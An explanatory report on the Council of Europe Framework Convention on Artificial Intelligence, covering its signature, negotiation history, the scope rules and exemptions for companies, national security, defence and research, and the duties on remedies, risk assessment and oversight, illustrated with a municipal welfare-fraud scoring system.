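# The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence: signature, obligations, exemptions and ratification

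## What the treaty is and how it came to be signed in Vilnius

The Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence (the Convention) is the first legally binding international treaty on AI. Governments that join it undertake to keep the development and use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, the three principles named in its full title. Nine countries and the European Union signed it on 5 September 2024 at a conference of justice ministers in Vilnius, Lithuania. The countries were Andorra, Georgia, Iceland, Moldova, Norway, San Marino, the United Kingdom, Israel and the United States. More governments have signed since, and the EU has ratified it, but the Convention was not yet in force by late October 2026.

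The treaty was signed in Vilnius because Lithuania then held the presidency of the Committee of Ministers, the Council of Europe's decision-making body, which is made up of the member states' foreign ministers. In May, the ministers had agreed to hold the signing there in September, according to the Council's *Lithuania takes over presidency of Committee of Ministers* (2024).

### The Council of Europe, and what a signature means

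The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation based in Strasbourg, with 46 member states. It is separate from the EU, though all 27 EU countries belong to it, alongside others such as the UK, Norway and Ukraine. The EU can pass laws that apply directly in its member countries, such as the AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689). The Council of Europe cannot do this and instead draws up treaties, which each government decides whether to join. Its best-known treaty is the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights, which has its own court in Strasbourg.

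A framework convention has the same legal force as a convention. The Council of Europe's treaty glossary lists framework conventions alongside conventions, agreements and charters, all of which are treaties under the Vienna Convention, the international agreement that sets the rules for treaties. The word "framework" describes the AI treaty's contents, which set general duties and leave the means to each government. In the preamble to the text that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature, the signatories also left room for further instruments on specific issues.

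According to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*, signing a treaty that requires ratification authenticates the text, shows that the state is willing to continue the treaty-making process, and entitles it to ratify. Signing does not bind the state to the treaty, but the state must refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. The state later ratifies by formally depositing its consent to be bound, and the treaty binds no one until enough states have done so. A state is called a Party once the treaty is in force for it.

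A government that signed the Convention and then did nothing more would breach very few obligations. For example, the Convention requires each Party to have an independent body that oversees compliance, but a British minister's signature in Vilnius did not oblige the UK to create one.

### What the Convention is for

Under Article 1, the treaty aims to make "activities within the lifecycle of artificial intelligence systems" fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The lifecycle runs from design to retirement. The Explanatory Report, a commentary that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty, gives examples of the stages: planning, data collection, model building and fine-tuning, testing, supply, deployment, monitoring and withdrawal. According to the report, the drafters were concerned with systems that could interfere with human rights, democracy or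 the rule of law, and did not set out to regulate AI technology as such or every use of it. The report helps in reading the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it.

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives", how to produce outputs that serve a stated or implicit objective. These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be capable of influencing a physical or virtual environment. The word "infers" is meant to exclude simpler software that only executes rules written entirely by people. The definition would therefore cover a model that has learned from past welfare claims which new ones look fraudulent, but not a program that calculates a welfare payment from a fixed formula.

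The wording comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, which had revised its definition on 8 November 2023. The drafters adopted it partly so that different AI rules would use the same terms. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), a Global Public Policy Institute study that draws on interviews, found that private-sector observers had also pressed for a clear and narrow definition in line with the OECD's.

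According to paragraph 13 of the Explanatory Report, no provision of the Convention "is intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations". The Convention applies each Party's existing obligations to AI. It does add procedural duties, such as ensuring that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, but the drafters presented these as ways of making existing rights effective. A Party may also meet its duties with laws it already has. The treaty repeatedly uses the phrase "adopt or maintain" measures, and the drafters regarded adopting and maintaining measures as potentially "equally sufficient".

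The same article can therefore require different things of different governments. Article 4 requires consistency with human rights obligations in "applicable international law" and in the Party's domestic law. For Norway, these include obligations under the European Convention on Human Rights and the Strasbourg court's judgments. For the United States, which does not belong to that convention, they would come from its own constitution and the human rights treaties it has ratified. This allowed countries with very different legal systems to sign one text. But Hoxtell recounts that the civil society groups AlgorithmWatch, Access Now and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) warned throughout the talks that a treaty without enforceable rights could become only a declaration of principles.

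### From expert paper to negotiation

The idea of a binding treaty was about five years old at the signing. In July 2019 the Committee of Ministers named AI a priority, and in September it set up an expert committee, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), to examine whether a legal framework was feasible. CAHAI published a feasibility study in December 2020 and consulted outside groups the following spring. It adopted its last paper at a meeting that ended on 2 December 2021.

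In that paper, the Council of Europe's *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (2022), the committee recommended a binding treaty covering public and private actors in all sectors. It also wanted countries outside Europe to be able to join, and cited the Council of Europe's cybercrime and data protection conventions as precedents. Those conventions then had 66 and 55 Parties respectively, many of them not members of the Council of Europe.

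The experts proposed more in some respects than governments later agreed to. They leaned towards a mix of duties for states and "direct, concrete and positive rights of individuals". For the public sector, they proposed a right to human review of decisions taken or informed by an AI system, with exceptions for legitimate overriding grounds. They wanted the treaty to allow for bans, and named social scoring and some biometric systems as candidates. To avoid repeating or fragmenting existing human rights law, they advised tailoring rights to AI only where current standards fell short. The final text is closer to the cautious part of that advice. Its duties fall on states, mostly in the form "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures".

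A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI) took over in January 2022. Its terms of reference, *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (Council of Europe, 2021), set a deadline of 15 November 2023 and gave each member state one vote. The EU and observer states such as the United States, Canada and Japan could attend but not vote. On 30 June 2022, the Committee of Ministers asked the CAI for a legally binding instrument, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

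By Hoxtell's account, the United States and the European Commission, which negotiated for the EU, dominated the talks even though neither had a vote. The Commission was still steering the AI Act through the EU's legislature and did not want a treaty that would conflict with it. Its officials deliberately slowed the work until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022, so serious negotiation began only in the spring of 2023. The Biden administration wanted democracies to agree on how governments should use AI, but it had no comprehensive domestic AI law on which to base its position and preferred high-level principles.

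### Who was in the room

The official list of participants has the 46 member states, the EU and eleven non-member states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Argentina, Peru, Uruguay, Australia, Japan, Israel and the Holy See. The Explanatory Report adds 68 civil society and industry representatives, who took part as observers but did not sit in the group that wrote the text.

The CAI's record of decisions for September 2022 (Council of Europe, 2022) provides for a drafting group "composed of potential Parties", meaning states and the EU. How that decision came about is disputed. The International Chamber of Commerce, a business organisation that was an observer, gave its account in *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023). It said that the United States had proposed the closed group, with support from Canada and the UK, and that the minutes presented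 the proposal as approved although the meeting had never formally approved it. The news site Euractiv reported much the same in January 2023. Its unnamed sources, in passages reproduced in Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, added that Washington had put pressure on the secretariat, which wanted the United States to sign the treaty.

Six organisations, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Istanbul Bar Association, complained in writing to the CAI's chair, the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, and asked to join the group or, failing that, to observe it. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the January session records that four member states backed closer observation. According to ICC, the committee itself nevertheless decided to keep the arrangement after the UK and the EU spoke in its favour.

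Governments and officials gave several reasons. Schneider said that involving outsiders in treaty-making had never meant opening every discussion to them, and that CAHAI had already consulted them widely. Euractiv reported that the United States wanted to keep countries' positions from becoming public. Officials whom Hoxtell interviewed cited speed and candour between states at a time when negotiating positions were leaking.

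Instead of a seat in the drafting group, Schneider offered observers a consultation procedure. The full committee, including observers, would meet before and after each drafting session. Observers would receive the new text within days, with an explanation of the changes, and could propose their own wording. Hoxtell found that in practice they had little time to respond and could not easily consult their own members, because the drafting group's papers were classified. A critic on the legal site Verfassungsblog (2023) contrasted this with CAHAI, where civil society had attended all the meetings, and blamed non-member states for the change. Observer groups were still protesting in July 2023, in a joint letter that appears in ECNL's *Council of Europe must not water down their human rights standards* (2023).

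Government officials told Hoxtell that arguments from the civil society observers had changed language in the treaty and, to a greater extent, in the Explanatory Report. Hoxtell also credits these groups with securing the requirement for impact assessments. Some critics described the groups as "excluded from the negotiations", which goes too far, because they could comment on the text even though they could not follow the bargaining that produced it.

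### The last draft and the adoption

Much was still undecided in the draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published on 18 December 2023, a month after the original deadline. Competing wordings appear in square brackets throughout, with no indication of which government wanted which. The article on scope had three versions, which differed over private companies and research, and there were four wordings for national security. Another article would have required measures to preserve health "[and the environment]". It was dropped, and the final preamble instead mentions health and the environment among the wider risks that governments should consider. The definition of an AI system, which the OECD had adopted less than six weeks earlier, already had almost its final wording.

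Negotiators finished work on the Convention in March 2024. According to the Council of Europe, the Committee of Ministers adopted it in Strasbourg on 17 May. Adoption fixed the text and meant the Convention could then be opened for signature, but it placed no duties on any government.

### What the signatories said

Marija Pejčinović Burić, the Council of Europe's Secretary General, said at the signing that she hoped ratifications would follow quickly. Each of the three largest signatories described the Convention in a way that suited its own plans.

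The Lord Chancellor, Shabana Mahmood, signed for the UK and said that "we must not let AI shape us – we must shape AI". In its press release, *UK signs first international treaty addressing risks of artificial intelligence* (2024), the UK government promised that existing laws and measures "will be enhanced", but only once the UK had ratified the treaty and brought it into effect. It gave no date for either step.

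Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, represented the EU in Vilnius. The EU would implement the Convention through the AI Act, which it had already passed, and other EU legislation where needed, according to *The European Commission signs historic Council of Europe Framework Convention* (2024), published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS. Before the EU could become a Party, its member governments still had to take a decision and the European Parliament had to consent.

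Richard Verma, a deputy secretary of state, signed for the United States. The US State Department (2024) called the Convention a "shared baseline for rights-respecting AI activities by governments". The department chose the words "by governments" carefully, because American negotiators had held from the start that they could accept binding rules for public bodies but not for private companies. The dispute over companies shaped the article on scope.

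## Deciding what the treaty covers: public bodies, companies and exempt uses

Article 3, the most disputed article of the negotiations, sets out which AI systems a government would have to bring into line with the Convention if it ratified. Parties must apply the whole treaty to public bodies but can choose how to deal with private companies. Defence and some research fall outside the treaty, and a Party may also leave out national security.

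### Public bodies and their contractors

Article 3(1)(a) of the convention covers AI activities by "public authorities, or private actors acting on their behalf". The Explanatory Report defines "public authority" broadly to include every public-law body, from a town council to a supranational organisation, and any private person who exercises official powers. Companies that provide public services under contract count as acting on an authority's behalf, so a government cannot avoid the treaty by outsourcing those services.

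Stoyanova (2025) explains in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that this matches the general international rules on when a state is responsible for the conduct of others. Under those rules, a private body's conduct counts as the state's if the law empowers the body to exercise governmental authority, or if the body acts on the state's instructions or under its control. The boundary is uncertain because lawyers disagree on what a public power is. One approach is to treat the functions that states have historically performed as public powers. That would cover a company running a prison, but the answer is less clear for a privately owned energy supplier.

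### What a Party must do about other companies

For companies that do not act for the state, Article 3(1)(b) requires each Party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. A Party can either apply Chapters II to VI, which contain most of the treaty's duties, to these companies or take "other appropriate measures". It must declare its choice when it signs or ratifies, and may amend the declaration at any time. The drafters expected Parties that chose other measures to develop their approach as their regulation of companies evolved, but the article does not prevent a Party that applies the chapters to companies from switching to other measures.

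According to paragraph 29 of the Explanatory Report, these other measures do not necessarily require new legislation. A Party must do more than acknowledge the risks, but it may use "administrative and voluntary measures". A government could therefore rely on a voluntary code of conduct for AI companies. It would still have to show that the code addressed the risks, and it could not use the provision to reduce its existing human rights obligations.

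Stoyanova finds it hard to draw a clear line between the two options, given how much freedom governments have over their measures. The options still differ in practice. Suppose a private employer's AI system violates a job applicant's rights. Chapter IV requires a Party that has chosen full application to ensure that the applicant can complain to a competent authority, while a Party that has chosen other measures could argue that it deals with the risk in some other way.

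### The declarations so far

By 23 October 2026, only three of the 21 signatories had submitted a private-sector declaration to the Council of Europe. The rest, including the UK, the United States, Canada and Japan, can wait until they ratify.

Norway declared on the day it signed in Vilnius that it would apply Chapters II to VI to private actors, without qualification. Ukraine signed on 15 May 2025 and chose "other appropriate measures", but did not name any. Its declaration mostly repeats the wording of Article 3, so Ukrainian companies cannot tell from it what they will have to do.

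The EU made its declaration when it ratified on 15 May 2026. Like Norway, it chose Chapters II to VI, but it will apply them through the AI Act, supported by other EU laws. The declaration covers companies "placing on the market, making available and using" AI systems in the EU. It does not mention designing or developing them, which the Convention covers as part of the lifecycle. The gap may be small in practice, because a company selling a high-risk system in the EU has to design it to meet the Act's requirements.

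The value of the EU's declaration therefore depends on the AI Act, and the EU has since delayed an important part of that law. The Act's detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products. Lawmakers said that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. The EU knew about the delay when it ratified the Convention. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release on the final vote, lists an announcement of the deal dated 6 May, nine days before ratification.

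High-risk systems already on the EU market when the requirements start to apply will be subject to them only if their design later changes significantly. A provider can keep selling new copies of the same model. Providers and users of such systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

In the meantime, companies must still comply with most of the AI Act's bans on harmful practices, which have applied since February 2025, and with other EU laws that cover AI, such as those on data protection. But if the Convention takes effect before December 2027, the EU will be relying on the AI Act before its main requirements for high-risk systems apply.

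### How governments reached the compromise on companies

The June 2022 draft and its early 2023 revision applied equally to AI activities by public and private actors, as Stoyanova shows by comparing the published texts. They also gave people specific rights, such as a right to human review. The negotiators removed both the equal coverage and these rights in the working draft of July 2023.

By December, the draft that the Council of Europe published had three options for companies:

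- Option A covered all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, whoever carried them out.
- Option B applied the treaty to public authorities and asked Parties to take "appropriate steps" on private entities.
- Option C covered everyone in principle, but Parties would address the risks from private entities "progressively".

It is difficult to establish which governments supported which option. When Stoyanova asked the negotiating committee's secretariat, it replied in April 2025 that states' positions were not publicly accessible. The best-known position is the American refusal to accept binding rules for companies.

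*Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (Ævarsdóttir, 2024) gives a participant's account of the last weeks of the talks. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic politician, followed them for the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments. She supported Option A, in line with the Assembly's earlier resolutions, but some governments would not accept it. Before the final meeting in March 2024, new proposals would have allowed states to opt out of covering companies. One proposal set strict conditions for opting out and still required states that did so to take steps against the risks. Ævarsdóttir would have accepted such a clause.

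The drafting group instead agreed on the system of declarations, but so late that, by her account, the full committee had no meaningful discussion of it. As part of the deal, Parties must report on what they do about companies as well as public bodies.

An opt-out would have made full coverage the default, and any government that wanted to exclude companies would have had to do so openly. The final article gives equal standing to full application and "other appropriate measures". Civil society groups had suggested something closer to an opt-out in a letter to the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken. They argued that if parts of the treaty conflicted with American law, the United States should seek an exception for itself rather than ask every other country to give up safeguards.

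### National security, defence and research

A Party "shall not be required" to apply the Convention to AI activities "related to the protection of its national security interests". This exemption is optional, so a government could apply the treaty to its intelligence agencies. The exemption can also cover private companies that do national security work. The article adds "the understanding" that exempt activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect democratic institutions. According to the Explanatory Report, any interference with human rights must have a basis in law, and must also be necessary and proportionate where a state's treaty obligations require this.

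The Convention does not define national security, which leaves governments considerable room to decide what to exempt. The Explanatory Report sets some limits. It keeps ordinary police work within the treaty unless national security is at stake, and "dual use" systems within it to the extent that they have other purposes. For example, if a security service and a local police force share a face recognition system, the government could exempt its use to find foreign spies but not its use to find shoplifters.

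The final wording is looser than three of the four versions in the Council of Europe's December 2023 draft. Those three referred to "essential" national security interests and allowed an exemption only "if" the activities complied with international law. Negotiators dropped "essential" and replaced "if" with "with the understanding that", which is less clearly a condition.

Article 3(4) excludes national defence from the treaty. The exclusion has no conditions and applies whether or not a Party chooses it. The wording comes from the Council of Europe's founding Statute, which excludes national defence from the organisation's work. Other international law still applies to military AI.

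Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The treaty would not cover a laboratory's tests of a recruitment tool on invented applicants, but it would probably cover tests on real applicants, because a faulty result could deny someone a job. The exemption is also limited because a system should "in principle" comply with the Convention once it becomes available, and the Explanatory Report extends this to the system's design and development.

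Neither document defines "made available". This matters when a company uses a powerful model internally for months before releasing it, or never releases it. The Explanatory Report's list of lifecycle stages includes "supply/making the systems available for use", separately from deployment. Pairing the phrase with "supply" suggests that a model becomes available when the developer provides it to others, in which case use by the company's own staff would not count. But "available for use" could also describe a model that thousands of the company's employees use.

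The exemption applies only to research and development, so it almost certainly does not cover a company that uses an unreleased model to decide which employees to dismiss. It is less clear whether it covers engineers who use the model to write code for its successor. Governments will have to decide this themselves unless the Conference of the Parties, the treaty's follow-up body, makes a recommendation.

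### Five examples

| AI system | Provision | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Welfare-fraud detection by a contractor for a public agency | Article 3(1)(a) | The whole Convention applies |
| A bank's credit score | Article 3(1)(b) | The Party must address the risks, in the way it has declared |
| An intelligence service's surveillance tool | Article 3(2) | The Party may exempt it, but human rights law still applies |
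| A military targeting system | Article 3(4) | Outside the Convention, but other international law applies |
| An unreleased model under test | Article 3(3) | Outside, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law |

The bank's customers would have different protection in different countries. Norway would have to apply Chapters II to VI to the credit score. Ukraine would have to address the risks, but has not said how. In the EU, assessing loan applications is one of the high-risk uses affected by the delay to the AI Act, as Euronews (2025) reported when the European Commission proposed the delay. A bank whose scoring system was on the market before December 2027 could avoid the high-risk requirements for longer, unless the design changed significantly.

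The rules for an unreleased model also depend on who tests it. The research exemption does not cover tests that could interfere with people's rights. If a company runs such tests, its government only has to address the risks under Article 3(1)(b), unless the company is working for a public authority. If a public agency runs them, the whole Convention applies.

### Objections to the limits, and the replies

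In March 2024, civil society organisations and academics published an open letter calling on negotiators to cover the public and private sectors equally. They wrote that leaving companies out would amount to "giving these companies a blank check". The European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, an observer at the talks, objected that a government could respond to the risks of private-sector AI with non-binding rules, even though private companies develop and deploy many AI systems.

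The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, had representatives in the EU's delegation. It warned on 11 March that a treaty limited to public authorities would contradict its own policy objective. The final text is broader, since it also requires Parties to address the risks from companies. But the Supervisor also predicted that such general provisions would lead countries to apply the treaty differently, and the declarations by Norway and Ukraine are early signs of this.

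One defence of the compromise is that wider membership required it. Ævarsdóttir disliked it but accepted that a treaty for countries with different legal traditions needed flexibility, and she valued the treaty's global reach. Five countries outside the Council of Europe have signed: Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. None had ratified by late October 2026, so the treaty did not yet bind them. An opt-out might also have satisfied the United States without offering European governments the same choice.

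The other reply is that existing human rights law still applies. The European Convention on Human Rights requires its member states to protect people from abuses by private actors, whatever those states declare under the AI treaty. This is a good answer for Ukraine or the UK, but a weaker one for the United States, Canada and Japan, which do not belong to that convention.

Ævarsdóttir thought it unrealistic to reopen the deal on companies, and the Parliamentary Assembly's legal affairs committee proposed no change to it in its draft opinion of April 2024. The committee instead urged all Council of Europe members to declare, when they ratified, that they would apply the treaty fully to companies. Two member states, Norway and Ukraine, have made declarations, and only Norway has chosen full application.

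The committee was stricter on security and defence. It proposed replacing both exemptions with a single provision that would let a Party restrict the treaty only where AI activities were "necessary" to protect national security or defence. Governments did not adopt this proposal. Article 3 of the signed treaty is almost identical to the version in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), which the Assembly had received for its opinion.

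Defenders of these exemptions can again answer that human rights law continues to apply, and the article on national security refers to it directly. The Conference of INGOs, which represents international non-governmental organisations at the Council of Europe, used the same point against the exemption. It argued that if the Convention only adapts existing rights to AI, there is no justification for leaving out national security. Human rights treaties already let states restrict many rights on security grounds when the restriction is lawful, necessary and proportionate. Ævarsdóttir added that the Council of Europe's updated data protection convention covers national security but allows exceptions.

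The critics have the stronger argument. An intelligence service in a member state remains bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, but its government need not apply to it the AI treaty's rules on assessing risks, keeping records and handling complaints. Those procedures could help someone discover that an AI system had violated their rights. Ævarsdóttir also noted that Parties need not report on the security activities they exempt, although they must report on how they deal with companies.

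The research exemption attracted less criticism, and the committee proposed no change to it. Amnesty International asked the Assembly to reject "blanket exemptions" for research and development, as well as for security and defence. The research exemption is not a blanket one, because the treaty still covers tests that could interfere with people's rights.

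## Carrying out the duties, and whether anyone can enforce them

Once the Convention is in force and a government has settled what the treaty covers, the government must carry out the duties in Chapters II to V. These duties bind the state, so a city or a company has to follow them only if the state imposes them, for example through a law or official instructions.

Suppose a city in a country that is a Party to the Convention uses a contractor's AI system to detect welfare fraud. The system was trained on past investigations and gives each new claim a risk score. Staff investigate the claims with the highest scores and can suspend payments while they do. The whole Convention applies because the city is a public authority.

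### Human rights and democratic processes

According to the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report, governments should meet the human rights duty in Article 4 by reviewing their existing laws and institutions and ensuring that these can still protect people as AI develops. For the welfare system, the government would check whether its privacy, equality and social security laws already dealt with the risks.

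The Explanatory Report describes Article 4 as "an obligation of result and not an obligation of means", so governments can choose their methods as long as the outcome respects human rights. Stoyanova finds this confusing because a state's responsibility for a harm under human rights law also depends on whether it knew or should have known about the risk, and whether it could reasonably have done more. She infers that the drafters were unsure, or could not agree, how demanding the duty should be. On this reading, one wrongly suspended payment would not prove that the country had breached Article 4.

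The first draft, from June 2022, was stricter about systems like the city's. It required public-sector AI to have an appropriate legal basis and governments to consider beforehand whether each use was necessary and proportionate. Negotiators weakened this provision in early 2023 and removed it that July. Those tests still apply under human rights law when a system interferes with someone's rights, but the Convention does not require the city to apply them to every AI system before using it.

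Article 5, on democracy and the rule of law, requires parties to take measures that "seek to ensure" that AI is not used to undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence or access to justice. They must also seek to protect public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. The Explanatory Report cites cybersecurity against foreign interference in elections and measures against disinformation as examples. The welfare system would raise an Article 5 problem if, for instance, claimants could not get a court to examine its role in a decision.

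### The seven principles

Articles 7 to 13 set out principles that each Party must apply in a way that suits its own legal system. The drafters deliberately kept them general, so the right-hand column gives possible applications rather than requirements.

| Article | Principle | What it could mean for the city |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Human dignity and individual autonomy | Staff consider a claimant's circumstances and do not rely on the score alone |
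| 8 | Transparency and oversight | The city records where the training data came from and can list the factors behind a score |
| 9 | Accountability and responsibility | Claimants can find out whether the city or its contractor answers for an error |
| 10 | Equality and non-discrimination | The city checks whether the system wrongly flags some groups more often than others |
| 11 | Privacy and data protection | The city follows data protection law when it combines claimants' records |
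| 12 | Reliability | The city checks the system's accuracy and security against technical standards |
| 13 | Safe innovation | A regulator lets the city try out the system under supervision |

The principles differ in strength. Articles 8, 9 and 11 require measures "to ensure" what they describe. Article 12 only requires a Party to take measures "as appropriate" to "promote" reliability. Article 13 is weaker still and only calls on governments to make supervised testing possible.

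Besides addressing discrimination, Article 10 commits Parties to adopt or maintain measures aimed at overcoming inequalities. Such measures matter when a system learns from old cases. If investigators used to concentrate on one neighbourhood, the records will show more fraud there, and the system may give its residents higher risk scores. Staff may then trust those scores too readily. The Explanatory Report also covers this problem, called automation bias. The equality committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, has warned that AI can make discrimination "less visible and more difficult to challenge".

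Transparency also has limits. The Explanatory Report accepts that even a system's designers often cannot trace exactly how it reached a result, and it lets governments balance disclosure against privacy, security and trade secrets. The city's contractor could therefore argue against revealing how its model works.

### What the claimant learns and how to contest a decision

Suppose the city suspends a claimant's payments after a high score. Article 14 requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, to the extent that the Party's international obligations already require them. The Council of Europe's treaty text adds three supporting duties:

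- **Documentation.** If a system could "significantly affect human rights", the Party must ensure that someone documents the relevant information about it and its use. Authorised bodies must receive this information, and affected people must receive it "where appropriate and applicable".
- **Information for a challenge.** The information must be sufficient for people to contest a decision that the system made or "substantially informed". Where relevant and appropriate, they must also be able to contest the use of the system itself.
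- **Complaints.** People must have an effective possibility of complaining to a competent authority.

The treaty does not list the documents the city must keep. Going by the Explanatory Report's comments on transparency, they could cover the system's purpose and known limitations, the data behind it, how the developers trained and tested it, and what the city did to reduce the risks. The claimant needs more specific information. For example, if the score was high because the declared income did not match a tax record, the claimant needs to know this to show that the record is wrong.

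The city's duty to tell claimants about the system is less certain. Article 15(2) covers notice only for people "interacting with" AI, such as someone using a chatbot on a government website. A person who fills in an ordinary form that a system later scores is not clearly interacting with AI. Even where the provision applies, a Party need only "seek to ensure" notice "as appropriate for the context". The Explanatory Report excludes cases where notice would defeat the system's purpose, and gives law enforcement as an example. A city looking for fraud might rely on this exclusion.

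Stoyanova concludes that the Convention contains no clear duty to tell people that a system is in use. But the claimant can hardly contest the system's part in a decision without knowing about it. If the score "substantially informed" the suspension, the duty to provide enough information for a challenge therefore implies that the city should disclose the system's role by the time it suspends the payments.

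Article 15(1) is firmer because each Party "shall ensure" that people have effective procedural guarantees under applicable law when an AI system significantly affects their enjoyment of human rights. According to the Explanatory Report, these guarantees should include human oversight, such as a review before or after the decision, by people with the necessary training and authority. For the claimant, this would mean an official who could examine the case and restore the payments.

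However, human review appears only in the Explanatory Report, not as a right in the treaty. The claimant may have a stronger basis for it in other laws, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which bans fully automated individual decisions, with many exceptions.

The Explanatory Report leaves each Party to interpret the words "significantly" and "substantially". The city could argue that it uses the score only to select claims for checking and that its staff make the decisions. If the country accepted this argument, the city would not have to give the claimant enough information to contest the system's role. Stoyanova objects that human rights law requires remedies for minor interferences as well as significant ones, although the procedures for minor ones can be simpler. The general duty to provide remedies in Article 14(1) has no such threshold, so the claimant could still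 seek a remedy for a violation but might lack the information needed to prove it.

### When the city must test the system, and who can ban it

Article 16 requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks of AI systems. The measures must take account of how severe and likely the harm is and, where appropriate, of the views of people whose rights a system may affect. They must apply throughout the system's life and include monitoring and written records of the risks.

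The treaty requires testing, "where appropriate", before a system is first used and again when it is significantly modified. Before launch, the city might run its system on old claims with known outcomes and compare error rates across groups. It would test again if it retrained the model or added a major new source of data, such as bank records. The treaty sets no maximum error rate and does not require an outside tester, though the Explanatory Report mentions access for independent auditors as an option.

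Governments can choose how to carry out these duties. They can sort AI systems into risk categories by law, leave the assessments to the organisations that run the systems, or require assessments only for certain types of system. Leaving out the city's system would be hard to justify, because the Explanatory Report lists the distribution of welfare benefits among the uses that could lead to human rights violations.

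If monitoring showed that the system was wrongly flagging many single parents, the city should record this and use it to revise its safeguards. Article 16(3) requires the country to have measures that "seek to ensure" that such harm is adequately addressed.

The treaty does not ban any use of AI. Under Article 16(4), each Party must assess the need for a ban, a moratorium or another measure for uses that "it considers" incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. On a literal reading, the duty arises only when a government already objects to the use. The government also chooses its response, so it could keep welfare scoring even if other Parties had banned it. The June 2022 draft provided for bans on systems with unacceptable levels of risk, but these had been removed by January 2023, according to Stoyanova.

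### HUDERIA, the Council of Europe's assessment method

Article 16 does not tell the city how to assess the risks. The Council of Europe has published a method for this, known as HUDERIA, which both public bodies and companies can use. The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, prepared the original proposal for CAHAI, the expert committee that preceded the treaty negotiations. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Methodology and Model* (2026) divides the method into four elements:

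1. **Context-based risk analysis (COBRA).** The city describes the system's purpose, its data, the role of its staff and the people it may affect. It looks for features that make harm more likely and maps the possible effects on people's rights. It then decides how much further assessment the system needs.
2. **Stakeholder engagement.** The city asks claimants and others, such as welfare advisers, what harm they foresee and how it might prevent it.
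3. **Risk and impact assessment.** The city examines each possible harm in more detail.
4. **Mitigation plan.** The city decides how to reduce the harm, how people can obtain remedies and when to review the system.

HUDERIA assesses each harm by its seriousness, the number and vulnerability of the people affected, its reversibility and its probability. If the city suspends a payment and the claimant misses the rent and loses a home, paying the money later will not restore it. The city might therefore decide to keep paying claimants until an official has reviewed their case.

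A low-risk system would need much less work. According to the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA* web page, the first element includes a sorting step, called triage, to avoid overburdening the operators of such systems. It can also lead an organisation to decide against building or using a system.

HUDERIA is not legally binding, and the Council of Europe does not intend it as an aid to interpreting the Convention. A Party can adopt part of it or use another method, provided that it meets the Convention's requirements on risk. Following HUDERIA would not prove that a Party has complied with the Convention.

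The guidance is also unfinished. The Committee of Ministers approved the general method in February 2025. The Council of Europe's *CAI Concludes with Final Plenary Meeting* (2025) reports that the negotiating committee adopted detailed resources for the first of the method's four elements at its last meeting that November. The organisation's website says the ministers approved these resources in February 2026, but the decision, the Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026), records only that the ministers' deputies "took note" of them. The difference has little practical effect because the guidance would not be binding either way. The April 2026 edition has no comparable resources for the other three elements.

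### Who checks that governments comply

Oversight is mainly national. Article 26 requires each Party to set up or designate at least one effective mechanism to oversee compliance. The mechanism must be independent and impartial, with the powers, expertise and resources it needs. A government could assign this role to its data protection authority or create a new body. The Explanatory Report also allows oversight units within government bodies, if they are sufficiently distant from the people they oversee.

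The June 2022 draft went further, providing for national supervisory authorities whose procedures could lead to a ban on a system. Stoyanova shows how later drafts reduced these to "oversight mechanisms" and removed the link to bans. The Council of Europe's updated data protection convention gives national authorities the power to issue decisions on violations and impose penalties, but the AI treaty does not specify such powers. The claimant may be able to complain to the oversight body, but the treaty does not guarantee that the body can overturn the city's decision. Stoyanova also notes that the Explanatory Report discusses the body's independence from government and parliament but not from companies.

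Each Party must report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about AI in public bodies and companies. The Conference consists of government representatives and decides the format of the reports. The Convention does not create a panel of independent experts to examine them.

The Conference can recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty. For instance, it could recommend reading "substantially informs" to cover any score that causes staff to open an investigation. This would help claimants. The recommendation would not be binding, but governments should take it into account in good faith, according to the Explanatory Report. The Conference can also hold public hearings, where civil society groups could raise problems that a government had left out of its report. The Conference has no fixed timetable, and the Council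 of Europe's Secretary General calls a meeting when necessary or when a majority of the Parties or the Committee of Ministers requests one.

If two Parties disagree about the treaty, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement through negotiation or another peaceful means of their choice. If both agree, they can take the dispute to the Conference, whose role is only advisory. The treaty does not let either Party force the other into court.

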